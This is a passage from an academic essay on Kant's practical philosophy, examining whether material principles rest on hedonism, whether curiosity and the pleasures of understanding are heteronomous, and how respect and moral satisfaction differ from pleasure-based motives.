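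Timmermann also holds that moral and prudential interests have no common measure, so the will has to choose between two different kinds of motive. This is a problem for the argument from the beggar and the theatre. If a person can choose between duty and happiness without a common measure, choosing does not require one. A defender of Kant could say that reason ranks duty and happiness, while two inclinations can be ranked only by quantity. But the mother with the free evening seems to rank her inclinations without measuring quantities of pleasure.

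Some of the disagreement is about happiness rather than motives. Rohlf (2013), in *Happiness in Kant and Rousseau*, reads Kant as holding that happiness consists in satisfying one's desires. *Kant's hedonism*, an article on the second *Critique*, ascribes to him a "prudential hedonism", on which happiness is a matter of pleasure although morality is not. A person could accept hedonism about happiness but reject it about motives, if she thought that a happy life is a pleasant one but that people often act for things other than their own happiness, as the woman with the car does.

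Rohlf's reading would make Theorem II much easier to defend. If happiness is the satisfaction of desires, anyone who acts on a desire does something towards her happiness, so all material principles belong together almost by definition. But the woman's drive would then count as self-love merely because the desire she satisfies is her own, and the term would no longer imply that she was seeking anything for herself.

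Barbara Herman has a different account of what Kant means by pleasure. She discusses the dispute in *Rethinking Kant's Hedonism* and sets out her view of desire in *The Will and its Objects* (2007), another chapter of the same book. In the second chapter cited, she explains pleasure as a "toward-relation", a way of being oriented to something that one might bring about. A hungry person who smells new bread has this relation to the bread. So does a person who sees someone in need and recognises that she ought to help, although in that case the orientation follows from a judgment of reason. Herman stresses that pleasure in this sense is not the same as pleasure that someone makes the end of her action.

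On this account, the telephone call puts the woman in a toward-relation to her friend's getting home, even if she expects no enjoyment. Herman draws mainly on the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which Kant published nine years after the *Critique*, but the preface to the *Critique* already defines pleasure in a similar way. Her account fits Theorem I, where pleasure is whatever relates the idea of an object to the person it moves. It fits Theorem II less well, because Kant speaks there of a sensation that someone expects from the object's existence, and an orientation towards an object is not such a sensation.

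Iain Morrisson takes the opposite view in a 2008 book. Louden reports in his review, *Kant and the Role of Pleasure in Moral Action*, that Morrisson draws on Kant's anthropological writings and concludes that Kant's account of how desires form commits him to a kind of hedonism. A hedonist of this sort might say that the woman became fond of her friend because his company pleased her, and that without such pleasure she would never have wanted to help him. That may well be true, but how she came to care about him doesn't settle what she is trying to achieve on a wet road at midnight.

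Morrisson also argues that non-moral actions are free and principled, although feeling affects them. Timmermann likewise reads Kant as a hedonist, but says that non-moral choice involves no freedom and "might just as well be mechanical". Reath suggests that Timmermann may still leave room for a free choice to side with prudence when morality is always available as an alternative. If so, the woman and the student are responsible for their principles on either reading.

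Kant's wording of Theorem II is hard to read without the hedonism, which is false of the father and the woman with the car. The philosopher John Hare thinks Kant's division of motives is too strict. In his view, as summarised in Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, "Eudaemonism," Section 3.2.3*, Kant needs a middle category for inclinations directed at a particular other person, which are neither universal like the moral law nor directed at oneself. The woman's motive belongs in this category because she would not have driven forty miles for just anyone, and she did not do it for herself.

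### What survives without it

Kant makes two claims about material principles, which are easy to confuse because they appear within a page of each other. The self-love claim is that everyone who acts on a material principle is ultimately seeking her own happiness. The contingency claim is that every material principle depends on a desire that a fully rational being could lack.

The self-love claim needs hedonism, or another premise that connects all of a person's desires with her own happiness. Without one, the woman's concern for her friend is connected with her own happiness only in that the concern is hers. Vazquez describes one possible substitute for hedonism in his account of the Stoics, who traced all human motivation to a natural impulse to preserve one's own constitution in a good state. They held that the Roman general Regulus benefited himself when he kept his promise to return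 to Carthage and let his captors torture him. This is egoism without hedonism, since Regulus was clearly not pursuing agreeable sensations. But it assumes that everyone always seeks her own good, and the woman with the car is as much a counterexample to that as to hedonism.

The contingency claim can do without any of this. Take the word "pleasure" out of Theorem I, and an argument remains:

1. A person holds a material principle because she already desires some object.
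2. No being desires such an object simply because it is rational.
3. A rational being could therefore lack the desire, and the principle would then give it no reason to act.
4. A practical law gives every rational being a reason to act, whatever it happens to want.
5. No material principle is a practical law.

The argument applies to the woman's principle of going to help this friend, and applying it doesn't distort her motives. The principle depends on her being fond of him. She could have been just as rational if she had never met him, or if she had met him and found him tiresome.

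The argument now depends on step 2. Kant supports this step with his psychology of pleasure. On his view, objects can move people only by pleasing them, and reason alone cannot tell anyone what will please, so reason alone cannot give anyone a desire for an object. A critic who rejects this hedonism can question step 2. Perhaps some things are good in themselves, and a rational being wants them simply because it sees that they are good. W. D. Ross's view of duty suggests this kind of possibility. Such a desire would be directed at an object, yet a rational being who lacked it would have failed to see that the object is good.

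Kant could make step 2 true by definition, by refusing to call a principle "material" if the desire behind it follows from reason. That would protect the argument, but it would no longer show that only the form of law can give rise to such a desire. To show that, he must at least assume that an object moves a person only through some receptivity that her being rational doesn't guarantee. This assumption is much weaker than hedonism, because it doesn't imply that the receptivity is for agreeable sensations. Herman's toward-relation would be an adequate account of how it works in ordinary desires. But it is still an assumption about how beings like us come to want things, and someone who believes in rational insight into goodness will reject it.

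### What the charge of heteronomy requires

In Theorem III, Kant connects these results to autonomy by reasoning that if a principle's object cannot make it a law, only its form can (5:27). In Theorem IV, he calls a will autonomous when form alone determines it, and explains heteronomy as dependence on a natural law of following some impulse or inclination. A heteronomous will gives itself only a "precept how rationally to follow pathological law", where "pathological" means based on feeling or sensibility, not related to illness.

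This description of heteronomy doesn't mention happiness or self-love. The woman with the car gives herself the precept of taking the main road because it floods less. Her fondness for her friend supplies the purpose that makes the precept worth following. She depends on that fondness just as much whether she wants his safety for its own sake or wants to be rid of her worry.

Kant does bring in self-love almost at once, saying in the remark that follows (5:34) that all material rules depend on the principle of one's own happiness. But a few lines later, his only objection to the sympathetic man is that we cannot assume the same need in every rational being, and "not at all in God". This is the contingency claim, and it does not accuse the man of secretly pleasing himself. It would apply equally to people whose sympathy was entirely unselfish.

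The self-love claim also lets Kant treat every earlier moral theory as egoism in disguise, and it supports his view that the will has only two options. The claim does describe some people accurately. At 5:35–36 he imagines someone recommending a steward who has excellent taste and enjoys learning, good company and even helping the needy, but who would use other people's money as his own whenever he was sure of not being caught. Anyone would think the recommendation a joke. The steward puts his own enjoyment before everything else, including his employer's rights. The woman with the car need not be like that. If the only car available belonged to a neighbour who had refused to lend it, she might call a taxi instead of taking it. Her principle would still depend on her fondness for her friend, so it would still be heteronomous.

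Kant's charge of heteronomy therefore requires the contingency claim, not the self-love claim. It also requires the premise that was missing at G 4:444, that a will gives itself only what belongs to it as a will. None of the theorems proves this premise independently. In Theorem IV, Kant moves from "this principle depends on a desire" to "the will does not give itself the law" as if the step were obvious.

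Dropping the hedonism nevertheless changes what Kant has to say about the student. Her maxim might be to read on in order to enjoy finding things out, or simply to read on in order to find things out. On the hedonistic reading, the second maxim amounts to the first. On the contingency claim, the second can be an accurate statement of her purpose. Even if she cares about what is in chapter nine and hardly notices whether she is enjoying herself, her principle is heteronomous if a rational being could be indifferent to the chapter. She therefore cannot rebut the charge of heteronomy by showing that she does not read for pleasure. To establish the charge, though, Kant has to show that a rational being could lack the desire to know, not just that she wants something.

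## Curiosity and the pleasures of the mind

Curiosity is the internally generated desire for which heteronomy is hardest to show. A being that never wanted chocolate could still reason, but it is hard to imagine one that reasoned but never wanted to know anything. Kant nonetheless makes no exception for the pleasures of learning, which he discusses in the first remark on Theorem II (KpV 5:22–25).

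### Higher and lower desires

Philosophers in the school of Christian Wolff divided desires into higher and lower. Roughly, a desire was lower if the idea behind it came from the senses, like the smell of a roast, and higher if it came from the understanding, like the thought of a proof. By this standard the student has a higher desire. Kant finds it surprising that otherwise acute people accept the division. His argument runs:

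1. The idea of a proof belongs to the understanding, and the idea of a roast belongs to the senses.
2. If either idea settles someone's choice by way of an expected pleasure, it can do so only because she is so made that it affects her agreeably.
3. In both cases this susceptibility is a matter of feeling, and she can know of it only from experience.
4. Both pleasures act on the same "vital force" in her, so they can differ only in degree.
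5. Both desires are therefore lower desires.

Kant supports step 4 with the argument from comparison that he illustrates with the beggar and the theatre. In his other examples, a man gives up a pleasure of the mind for another pleasure. He returns an instructive book unread to avoid missing a hunt, although he will never be able to get the book again. He walks out of a fine speech so as not to be late for dinner, and he leaves a rational conversation, of a kind he usually values highly, for the gaming table. Kant compares him to someone who wants money to spend and doesn't care whether the gold was dug out of a mountain or washed out of the sand, as long as everyone accepts it at the same value. Likewise, a man who cares only for the enjoyment of life doesn't ask where a pleasing idea came from.

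This is no more convincing than it was in the case of the beggar, since the man can choose between the book and the hunt without measuring either. The comparison with gold has another weakness, because someone who exchanges ten ounces of mountain gold for twelve ounces of river gold loses nothing. The man may enjoy the hunt more than he would have enjoyed the book and still regret, years later, that he never found out what was in it, a loss that more hunting would not make up for.

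John Stuart Mill later argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the pleasures of the intellect are better in quality, so that people who know both kinds would not trade them for any amount of the lower kind. Even if he is right and step 4 is false, the student still faces the difficulty raised in steps 2 and 3, because she can have Mill's superior pleasure only if she is the sort of being who enjoys learning. Kant's case against her depends on this susceptibility and does not need the claim about quantity.

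### Pleasures that do not wear out

Among the pleasures of the mind, Kant mentions those of merely exercising our powers, feeling our strength of mind as we overcome obstacles, and cultivating our talents. He says we rightly call these pleasures more refined because they are more in our power than others, do not wear out, and increase our capacity to enjoy more of them while also improving us. This description fits the student's night, when she gets a proof to work on the fourth attempt, is delighted, and turns the page looking for a harder one.

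The remark that such pleasures are more in our power does not show that she is autonomous, because they still depend on her tastes, and that is the dependence Kant is concerned with. A man who loves opera depends on singers and ticket prices, while a prisoner who loves mathematics can do it in his head, and his jailers cannot take it from him. The prisoner's pleasure does not depend on his circumstances, but if he found mathematics tedious, he could not start to enjoy it by deciding to.

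Kant thinks that refining a pleasure does not change how it moves the will, because even a refined pleasure presupposes "a feeling for it implanted in us". He compares people who think otherwise to ignorant dabblers in metaphysics, who imagine matter so fine that it makes them giddy and then suppose that they have conceived of something spiritual, though it is still matter.

But elsewhere in the book, at KpV 5:118, Kant complains that inclinations grow when we indulge them and always leave a greater void than the one we meant to fill. He does not mention learning there, but the complaint describes the student about as well as the praise does. Every book she finishes leaves her wanting to read more, which could be described as either an increased capacity for enjoyment or a greater void.

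Kant prefers Epicurus to the philosophers who hold that pleasure moves the will but still rank some desires as higher. As far as Kant can tell, Epicurus traced many pleasures to the use of our higher cognitive powers and still held that they were the same in kind as the coarsest ones. Kant thinks this was consistent, because if ideas can move us only through the pleasure we expect from them, none of our desires is higher than the rest. If pure reason can instead determine the will by the mere form of a rule, without any prior feeling, then a desire is higher when reason determines it in this way. By this standard, the second student has a higher desire than the first, although they are reading the same chapter.

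### The learned steward

Kant describes a dishonest steward who has refined pleasures (KpV 5:35–36). The person recommending him mentions his love of learning so that no one will suspect him of vulgar selfishness. But a steward who embezzles to buy books is as dangerous as one who embezzles to gamble, and he may continue embezzling for longer if the pleasures of learning really do not wear out.

Kant adds that the steward values the means only for the sake of the end. Wanting to know something does not by itself rule out any way of finding it out. Eighteenth-century anatomists bought stolen corpses, some no doubt because they wanted to understand the body. Whatever stops a curious person from doing such things must be something other than her curiosity.

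The example shows that curiosity could not be the foundation of morality, but the student never claimed it was. She may object that Kant has been discussing pleasure, whereas she wants knowledge whether or not it pleases her, and that knowledge is surely what reason is for.

### Reason's interest in knowing more

In a note near the end of the *Groundwork* (G 4:459–460), Kant returns to the difference between taking an interest in an action and acting from interest. He calls reason's interest direct when the universal validity of the maxim is enough to determine the will, and indirect when reason can determine the will only with the help of another object of desire or a special feeling. He then says that the "logical interest of reason", which is to extend its insight, is never direct but always presupposes purposes for which we use our reason.

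On the better reading, Kant means that the possibility of learning something never settles by itself what a person is to do. She must first have made it her purpose to learn it. He would be wrong if he meant that people want knowledge only for the sake of something else, since the student wants to learn the algebra with no exam to pass and no plans to use it. He would also be contradicting his own observation that people enjoy cultivating their minds. The student's purpose may be only to know what is in chapter nine, but she still has to have that purpose, and being rational does not give it to her.

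The *Critique of Practical Reason* offers some support for that last step. At KpV 5:119–120 Kant ascribes an interest to every power of the mind. The interest of speculative reason, or reason used for knowing rather than acting, is to extend knowledge of its objects up to the highest a priori principles. Kant holds that keeping our principles and assertions free of contradiction is a condition of having reason at all, whereas extending knowledge is only an interest. A bookkeeper who never contradicts himself and corrects every error he finds, but has never wondered about anything outside his ledgers, meets that condition. The student could therefore lack the desire to know more and still be rational.

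Kant also describes people who seem to have lost the desire for knowledge. At G 4:395–396 he writes that those with the most experience in using their reason often come to hate it. When they add up what they have gained even from the sciences, which now seem to them a luxury of the understanding, they find that they have brought themselves more trouble than happiness. They reach this conclusion by reasoning, so they have not lost the ability to reason. They were judging learning by the happiness it brought, and someone who never studied for the sake of happiness might not tire of it in this way. Still, they are evidence that a person can lose her love of knowledge and keep her ability to reason.

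Curiosity is a difficult case because Kant calls the extension of knowledge an interest *of reason*, and a desire that came from reason would not obviously be alien to a rational will. He says at KpV 5:121 that this interest is only conditional and is complete only in the practical use of reason, which makes it subordinate but still an interest of reason.

### Pleasure in discovered order

Kant made the problem worse two years later in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790, cited here as KU). In the introduction, he discusses a pleasure very like the student's and says that it has an a priori ground.

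Judgment, in this book, is the ability to think of a particular thing as falling under something universal, such as a rule or a law. Sometimes we already have the universal and need only apply it, as when a child who knows that every change has a cause looks for what made a noise. At other times we have only the particulars and must look for a law that covers them. Kant calls this *reflective* judgment. The search might fail, because every change in nature could have a cause and yet there could be so many unrelated kinds of causes that no human being could make a system of them. Investigators can't rule this out in advance, but they have to proceed as if it were false.

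When the search succeeds, we are pleased. Merritt, in *Kant on the Pleasures of Understanding*, points out that Kant's explanation of this pleasure (KU 5:187) begins from a general principle about aims. With that principle in place, the argument goes as follows:

1. Attaining any aim brings pleasure.
2. The understanding has a necessary aim, which is to bring unity of principle into our knowledge of nature.
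3. As far as we can see, nature need not have been such that this aim could succeed.
4. When we do find such unity, we therefore feel a pleasure whose ground is a priori and valid for everyone.

Step 3 explains why we don't enjoy every successful use of our minds. Nobody is delighted to learn that a noise had a cause, since we could not have experienced it as an event in nature if it had none. But Kant says we feel a very marked pleasure, and often admiration, when two seemingly unrelated laws turn out to follow from a single principle. He has in mind cases such as Newton's discovery that one force accounts for both a falling stone and the moon's orbit.

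This admiration, he says, does not cease even when we are quite familiar with its object. A more basic pleasure has faded. We no longer enjoy the fact that nature is comprehensible at all, for example that there are kinds of things, so that most of what we learn about one oak holds for the next. Kant is sure that this pleasure existed once. Since the most ordinary experience would be impossible without it, it gradually became mixed up with mere cognition, and we stopped noticing it. (Engineers have built a somewhat similar fading into the reward called learning progress, which falls to nothing once a machine has mastered an activity.)

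Merritt explains the idea of an unnoticed pleasure by comparing it with health. A healthy person has no particular sensation of being healthy, but she enjoys things like a swim in the sea at dawn, and such enjoyments keep her doing what keeps her well. Merritt suggests that understanding as such also has its own pleasure, which sustains our interest in understanding and which we notice when we find something beautiful. On Merritt's account, the pleasure of someone who lingers over a flower depends on a general desire to understand, even though she isn't trying to find out anything about the flower. Merritt thinks any of us *ought* to feel this attraction. However, there is little textual evidence that the pleasure sustains our interest. Kant may mean only that ordinary experience would be impossible if nature were not comprehensible, and not that it would be impossible without the pleasure.

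Even without Merritt's extension, the passage conflicts with the remark on Theorem II, where Kant said that we can know only from experience whether an idea will please us. People can predict that they will enjoy getting whatever they want, but this exception looked harmless because they still had to learn from experience what they wanted. In the later book, Kant removes that need for experience in one case. Every finite mind that has to search for nature's laws aims to find unity among them. The student could therefore have known before she opened a book that she would enjoy finding one principle behind two results, though she would still have had to find out which book contained them.

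Elizondo (2014) uses Kant's own moral psychology to argue that some pleasures are rational by nature rather than empirical. His argument is about the pleasure of acting morally, so it doesn't directly cover algebra. But if there is even one rational pleasure, Kant cannot class the student's motive with the glutton's just because both are pleasures. He has to consider where each pleasure comes from, which he tells us to ignore in the remark on Theorem II.

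### A law for judgment only

Kant could reply from the same pages, where he says that this pleasure arises merely from the relation of an object to our power of knowing, and that the purposiveness involved does not refer at all to the faculty of desire. On this view, the student's pleasure at seeing two results come together is not, as such, a motive for anything.

For Kant, the understanding gives universal laws to nature, such as the law that every change has a cause, and reason gives a law to the faculty of desire. When we reflect on nature and look for order in it, we follow a principle that we give only to our own reflection, and that we neither impose on nature nor learn from it. Kant calls this *heautonomy* (KU 5:185–186), adding the Greek word for "oneself" to "autonomy". The principle appears in science in familiar maxims: nature takes the shortest way, nature makes no leaps, and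 its great variety falls under a few principles. Kant insists that these maxims state how we ought to judge, not how people actually think.

Heautonomy does not make the student's decision to study through the night autonomous, though a defender of curiosity might appeal to it because it sounds like an even purer form of self-government than autonomy. When she notices at a quarter to four that two theorems in chapter eight resemble each other and looks for a single principle behind them, she does follow a rule that she gives herself. But that rule does not settle whether she should be awake at that hour, just as a translator's excellent rule of preferring the simpler reading of a damaged line will not help him decide whether to take the job. The student's maxim is a policy about what to do with her night, and no principle of reflection could supply that.

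The a priori ground of the pleasure also does not extend to her desire for it. Every mind that searches for order may be bound to feel pleasure on finding it, but she reads on because she wants more of that pleasure. Someone else could enjoy such discoveries when they happened to come, without ever looking for one.

This works as an answer to the claim that curiosity gives the will a law. It is less successful with the claim that a rational being could lack the desire to know, because Kant needs the pleasure to have nothing to do with desire and yet explains it as the pleasure of attaining an aim. Treating the understanding's "aim" as a function, as pumping blood is the function of the heart, would not explain the pleasure, since people take no pleasure in each successful heartbeat. They enjoy attaining aims they have, and having an aim normally involves wanting something. Kant writes at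 KU 5:184 that when we find unity among nature's laws, we rejoice because we are, strictly speaking, "relieved of a want".

Kant could say that wanting to find a law is part of looking for one, and that a being who isn't looking has no such want. But a finite rational being probably could not exist without ever looking, if looking includes sorting things into kinds, because without that sorting it would have no connected experience. So every finite mind seems to need some minimum of curiosity.

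That minimum requires far less than algebra. A child who can tell cats from dogs has already met a good part of it, and Kant says we have stopped noticing the pleasure that goes with it. The pleasure that keeps the student awake comes from finding more order than ordinary experience requires. Kant says the principle of reflective judgment leaves open how far such order extends. If someone told us that deeper knowledge of nature must end in a variety of laws that no human being could reduce to a principle, we would accept it, although we listen more gladly to anyone who offers hope of simplicity. We can evidently stop looking for more order at some point and still judge competently. The part of the desire to know that a finite mind cannot do without therefore does not explain why anyone reads until four.

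### Needs of reason

Elsewhere Kant describes a search with no end. The *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) begins with the claim that human reason is burdened by questions it cannot dismiss, because its own nature prescribes them, and cannot answer, because they exceed its powers. These are questions about the unconditioned, such as whether the series of causes has a beginning. Kant later writes of reason's needs, striving and satisfaction. If he means this literally, reason has a curiosity of its own, and the student might claim to share in it.

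Kleingeld (1998), in *The Conative Character of Reason in Kant's Philosophy* ("conative" means involving striving or wanting), asks what Kant can mean when he describes reason as having needs and being satisfied. Taken literally, this language implies that reason has feelings, since needs and satisfaction involve feeling. But Kant holds that every feeling belongs to sensibility, whatever causes it, so he cannot consistently ascribe one to reason. In a note to *What Is Orientation in Thinking?* (8:139), he writes, "Reason does not feel; it sees its lack", and adds that it then produces the feeling of a need "through the drive for knowledge".

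The note suggests that reason causes a need in the human being without having the need itself. Kleingeld thinks that this leaves a gap, because seeing that one's knowledge is incomplete is different from wanting to complete it. A finite rational being could have the idea of a complete system, realise that its knowledge fell short of it, and not care. A third reader, for example, might finish chapter eight, see that it leaves open a question that chapter nine would answer, and shut the book without regret. He would have made no mistake about algebra and would not have contradicted himself.

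Kleingeld raises this possibility as an objection to explaining reason's needs by facts about human beings. Kant relies on needs of reason to justify belief in God and immortality, and he says that every finite rational being has the need of practical reason. He could not say this if that need depended on a peculiarity of human psychology. For the question about curiosity, however, the indifferent reader is the example Kant needs, a rational being who understands what there is to know but lacks the desire to know it.

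Kant holds that when neither proof nor disproof is possible, reason's interest decides what we may assume. Kleingeld can find no way to state this argument without words such as "need" and "interest", so she argues that the vocabulary is more than decoration. She proposes that it is symbolic in Kant's technical sense, in which a symbol rests on a likeness between two relations and not between two things. Kant's example is a handmill as a symbol of absolute monarchy: the king's relation to his subjects is like the mill's relation to what it grinds. Similarly, reason stands to certain ideas and assumptions as an organism stands to the object of its needs. Kleingeld claims only that Kant had the means to develop this view, not that he held it. Scaglia (2024), in *Reason and Its Bedürfnis* (the German word means "need"), also treats the needs as characteristic of reason itself, and adds that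 reason aims at the whole but works properly only within limits.

On the symbolic reading, a need of reason justifies ways of thinking, such as regarding the order of the world as if a supreme intelligence had arranged it. It is not a craving that could keep someone from going to bed. Like the principle of reflective judgment, it does not provide a policy for how to spend the night.

Kant also limits these needs in ways that exclude most of the student's questions. In the preface to the second *Critique* (KpV 5:5), he says that the needs of speculation are hypothetical. We must make certain assumptions *if* we want to carry reason to its furthest limits in speculation, and he calls the purposes of speculation arbitrary, meaning that we may choose whether to have them. In a later note (5:142), he says that a need belongs to pure reason only if it arises from a problem that reason cannot avoid,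 and that all other needs are needs of inclination. Whether anything exists necessarily might be such a problem, but the question left open at the end of chapter eight is not.

However, the third reader would be impossible if the "drive for knowledge" in Kant's note belonged to reason. Kant compares the feeling of reason's need with moral feeling, which he thinks reason produces. Kleingeld observes that Kant explains in detail how the moral law affects beings who love themselves and think too well of themselves, but never gives a matching account for knowledge. He introduces the drive without saying where it comes from.

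Merritt discusses a passage in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:215) where Kant lists a natural drive to enlarge our knowledge alongside the drives for food and sex. He puts it in a special group with the drive for honour, and Merritt takes this to mean that both have the potential to express our rational nature in a way that hunger cannot. She notes that Kant considers the untrained desire to know a source of error, since it tempts people to claim more knowledge than they have. It needs cultivation to become an expression of reason, and Kant gives three maxims for this (KU 5:294): to think for oneself, to think from the position of everyone else, and to think consistently. Following these maxims takes intelligence, but a person also has to care whether her thoughts are her own and whether others could understand them.

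This is probably the best case for the student that can be made from Kant's own works. Years of study have disciplined her curiosity, which was once a raw appetite for facts. She checks her proofs, asks how a sceptical reader would see them, and gives up results she was fond of. But if she holds herself to these standards because she enjoys thinking well, as another person enjoys playing the violin in tune, her principle still depends on what pleases her. She might instead hold herself to them because she thinks that anyone with a mind ought to use it this way, whether or not they enjoy it. Kant does regard cultivating one's mind as a duty (6:387), but if she reads on because of that duty, she has the second student's reason.

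## Desires that reason itself produces

The second student, who reads because she could not will that everyone neglect their abilities, may enjoy chapter nine as much as the first student does. Her enjoyment also arises within her, but Kant would not call her principle heteronomous. He holds that reason produces some feelings and desires, and that a person can act with them, or even because of one of them, and still act autonomously. His explanation of this exception shows what he objects to in the first student's curiosity.

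### Respect

Kant's main example is respect. At KpV 5:76–77 he describes meeting a man of humble rank who is more upright than he is, and says that his own mind bows to this man whether he chooses it or not. Suppose a woman who pads her expense claims learns that a junior colleague has handed back an overpayment nobody would have noticed. She isn't fond of him and wants nothing from him, but she can't help thinking better of him than of herself. Kant would say that her respect is really for the law of honesty, because her colleague has shown her that a person can keep it.

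In a note at G 4:401, Kant answers the suspicion that "respect" is only a name for some obscure feeling. He agrees that it is a feeling, but says that it is "self-wrought by a rational concept" and does not come from any outside influence. The smell of bread pleases a hungry woman because she is receptive to it. Respect arises because she recognises something as a law for her. In the *Critique* (5:72–79), Kant explains how this recognition produces a feeling:

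1. A person recognises that a law binds her whatever she happens to want.
2. This recognition limits her self-love to what the law allows. It also destroys her self-conceit, which is Kant's name for treating one's own wishes as if they were laws.
3. Inclinations rest on feeling, so she feels any check on them, and this feeling is painful. Kant calls it humiliation.
4. Her self-conceit was an obstacle to acting on the law, and whatever weakens an obstacle to an activity helps that activity.
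5. The same recognition therefore has a positive side, which is her esteem for the law that humbled her. This is respect.

Kant says this is the first and perhaps only case in which we can know without experience how a thought will affect our feelings. In Theorem I he denied that we could ever know this about the thought of an object, but the thought in step 1 is of a law.

Step 5 is the least convincing. A man humbled by losing an argument in public may only resent the winner. Kant remarks that we look for faults in admirable people, even dead ones, to lighten the burden of respecting them. He takes this as evidence that we already feel the respect we are trying to escape. That is plausible for the woman with the expense claims, who might tell herself that her colleague was only trying to impress the auditors. But it does not prove that everyone whom a law humbles will also esteem it.

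Kant also admits that nobody can explain how a mere thought, containing nothing sensible, produces pleasure or pain (G 4:460). In the *Critique* he claims to show only that respect must accompany recognition of the law, not how this is possible.

### Moral interest and sense-free inclination

People who respect the law also take an interest in it. Kant says at G 4:460–461 that the law interests us because it holds for us. If it held for us only because we took an interest in it, that would be heteronomy.

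Two jurors might listen to the evidence with equal care. One listens because crime fascinates him, and he would have no reason to pay attention to a dull dispute about invoices. The other listens because the defendant is entitled to a fair hearing. She cares a great deal about getting the verdict right, but the defendant was entitled to that hearing before she cared and would still be if she stopped.

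Kant generalises this point in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In the *Critique* he had left open whether pleasure always comes before desire. He answers in the *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (6:211–213) that pleasure always accompanies desire but can be either its cause or its effect. When the pleasure must come first, the habitual desire is an inclination in the usual sense. When the pleasure can only follow, because reason has already determined what the person desires, he calls it an intellectual pleasure. As a concession to ordinary speech, he also allows "inclination" for a habitual desire that arises from a pure interest of reason. Later translators call this a "sense-free inclination", and Kant insists that it is the effect of the rational interest, not its cause.

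Kant gives no example there, but in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (6:402) he describes something that fits. He interprets the command to love one's neighbour as a command to do good to him, and predicts that love will follow. A man might start visiting an elderly neighbour because he thinks he ought to, and a year later have a habitual desire to go, so that he looks forward to the visits and would miss them if they stopped.

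The second student could acquire a love of learning in the same way. If she studies for years out of a duty to cultivate her mind, she may become as restless as the first student during a week without books. So two people can have the same curiosity, though it may be an inclination in the usual sense in only one of them.

But a desire's origin in reason is not enough to keep a principle autonomous, because autonomy depends on the agent's present ground for holding the principle. Suppose the second student gradually forgets about the duty and reads only because she loves reading. Reason helped to produce that love, but she now holds her principle because of what she enjoys, and by Kant's standard it has become material. Kant says that even an inclination to do what is right can make moral maxims more effective but cannot produce any (KpV 5:118).

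### The order of determination

Respect, moral interest and sense-free inclination all depend on a principle that a person already has reason to hold. Kant states the test most plainly at 6:378. A pleasure is pathological, meaning based on sensibility, if a person must feel it before she will act in accordance with the law, and moral if she must recognise the law before she can feel it. More generally, a will is heteronomous when a person adopts a principle because of a prior feeling, but not when she adopts it for its fitness as a law and the feeling follows.

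Kant speaks of a pleasure that *must* precede the action, so a feeling comes "first" when the person would have no reason to hold her principle without it. Being earlier in time is not enough. A woman who sees a man collapse in the street may feel pity before she thinks of duty, and she may still help him on a principle that does not depend on pity.

The test separates the two men in Kant's example of the happiness of others (KpV 5:34–35), one of whom helps from sympathy and the other because of the form of law. Kant sets out the second man's reasoning very briefly. With a premise that he supplies later (6:393), it goes as follows:

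1. The man wants his own happiness, as every finite being does.
2. He also wants other people to help him when he is in need, and so to treat his happiness as one of their ends.
3. He can will this as a law only if it holds for everyone, and then he must treat their happiness as one of his ends.
4. He therefore restricts his original maxim and adds the happiness of others to it.

Step 3 concerns what this man can will for everyone, so it still applies when he is sure of getting help anyway or when the person in need could never repay him. A critic might say that he helps others only so that they will help him, but that would be a different argument, which would lose its force in both cases. His wish for help gives the law something to apply to, and Kant says that the restriction alone, without any further incentive, gives rise to the obligation.

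The argument has more trouble with someone who wants no help. At G 4:398 Kant imagines a man who bears his own sufferings with great patience and expects others to do the same. Such a man might be content with a law under which nobody helped anybody, and then step 2 would be false of him. Kant could rightly reply that no finite being can be certain of never needing help, but a sufficiently stubborn man might accept the risk. This is a difficulty for Kant's derivation of the duty to help, but it does not affect the distinction between the two grounds on which a person might hold the principle of helping.

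To separate these grounds, Kant imagines in the same passage that a kind man's own grief ends his feeling for others but leaves him able to help them. If his principle depended on sympathy, he now has no reason to act on it, but if he held it because of its form, he still has a reason to help and can do so despite his indifference. He may have had both the sympathy and the principle before his grief, and Kant does not ask him to give up his sympathy or his aim. The happiness of others may remain the matter of his maxim as long as his desire for it is not the condition of his having the maxim.

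### Whether respect is one more susceptibility

Kant objected that the first student's principle depends on a susceptibility to a certain pleasure. Respect also requires a susceptibility. Kant says at 6:400 that a human being without any moral feeling would be morally dead. So it may seem unfair to count the first student's susceptibility against her but not the second student's.

Kant can answer that the moral law holds for every rational being, including God, who cannot feel respect because he has no sensibility and so no inclinations for the law to check (KpV 5:76). If so, the law's validity does not depend on respect. Human beings need the feeling because their inclinations can resist what they recognise as right. The first student's enjoyment has a larger role than respect does, since it is both her reason for reading on and what moves her to do it.

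This answer assumes that the law is valid independently of anyone's feelings. A follower of David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, would deny this and say that what Kant calls respect is just the second student's strong desire to live by principles fit for everyone. Kant does not try to refute this view from a more basic premise. He calls our consciousness of the law a "fact of reason" (KpV 5:31) because we cannot derive it from anything we knew before. The exception for respect therefore depends on this fact. If the Humean is right, the second student's principle is as material as the first's, and nobody's will is autonomous in Kant's sense.

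### Acting for the satisfaction

Christian Garve, Kant's contemporary, objected in 1792 that people may do their duty for the satisfaction it can bring. Walschots (2017), in *Kant on Moral Satisfaction*, quotes Garve's confession that he could distinguish in his head between the wish to deserve happiness and the wish for happiness, but could not find the distinction in his heart.

Kant accepts that such a satisfaction exists and calls it self-contentment. At KpV 5:117–118 he describes it as a negative satisfaction with one's existence, in which one is conscious of needing nothing. It comes from being aware that one can act independently of one's inclinations, which always bring some discontent. Walschots contrasts it with happiness, which is contentment with one's condition and depends partly on luck. A man who has told an awkward truth and lost a promotion may be unhappy with his condition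 and still be content with himself.

Kant replies to Garve (6:377–378) with the same charge of circularity that he brings against Hutcheson's moral sense. A man can expect contentment from telling the truth only if he already thinks himself bound to tell it. If he told it only to enjoy the contentment, he would lack the moral motive that the contentment depends on. Garve's explanation therefore treats an effect of the moral motive as its cause.

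Hutcheson faced a similar objection, and Walschots thinks Kant's answer is better. Hutcheson argued that nobody can make himself benevolent at will, just as a bribe might make a man do someone a service but could not make him love that person. But he conceded that someone who wanted the pleasure of being benevolent could produce benevolence indirectly, by attending to people's good qualities. Walschots argues that Kant rules out even this indirect method. At KpV 5:38 Kant says that a man must be at least half honest to form an idea of this satisfaction, and that it comes with frequent practice. So no single self-interested act could obtain it.

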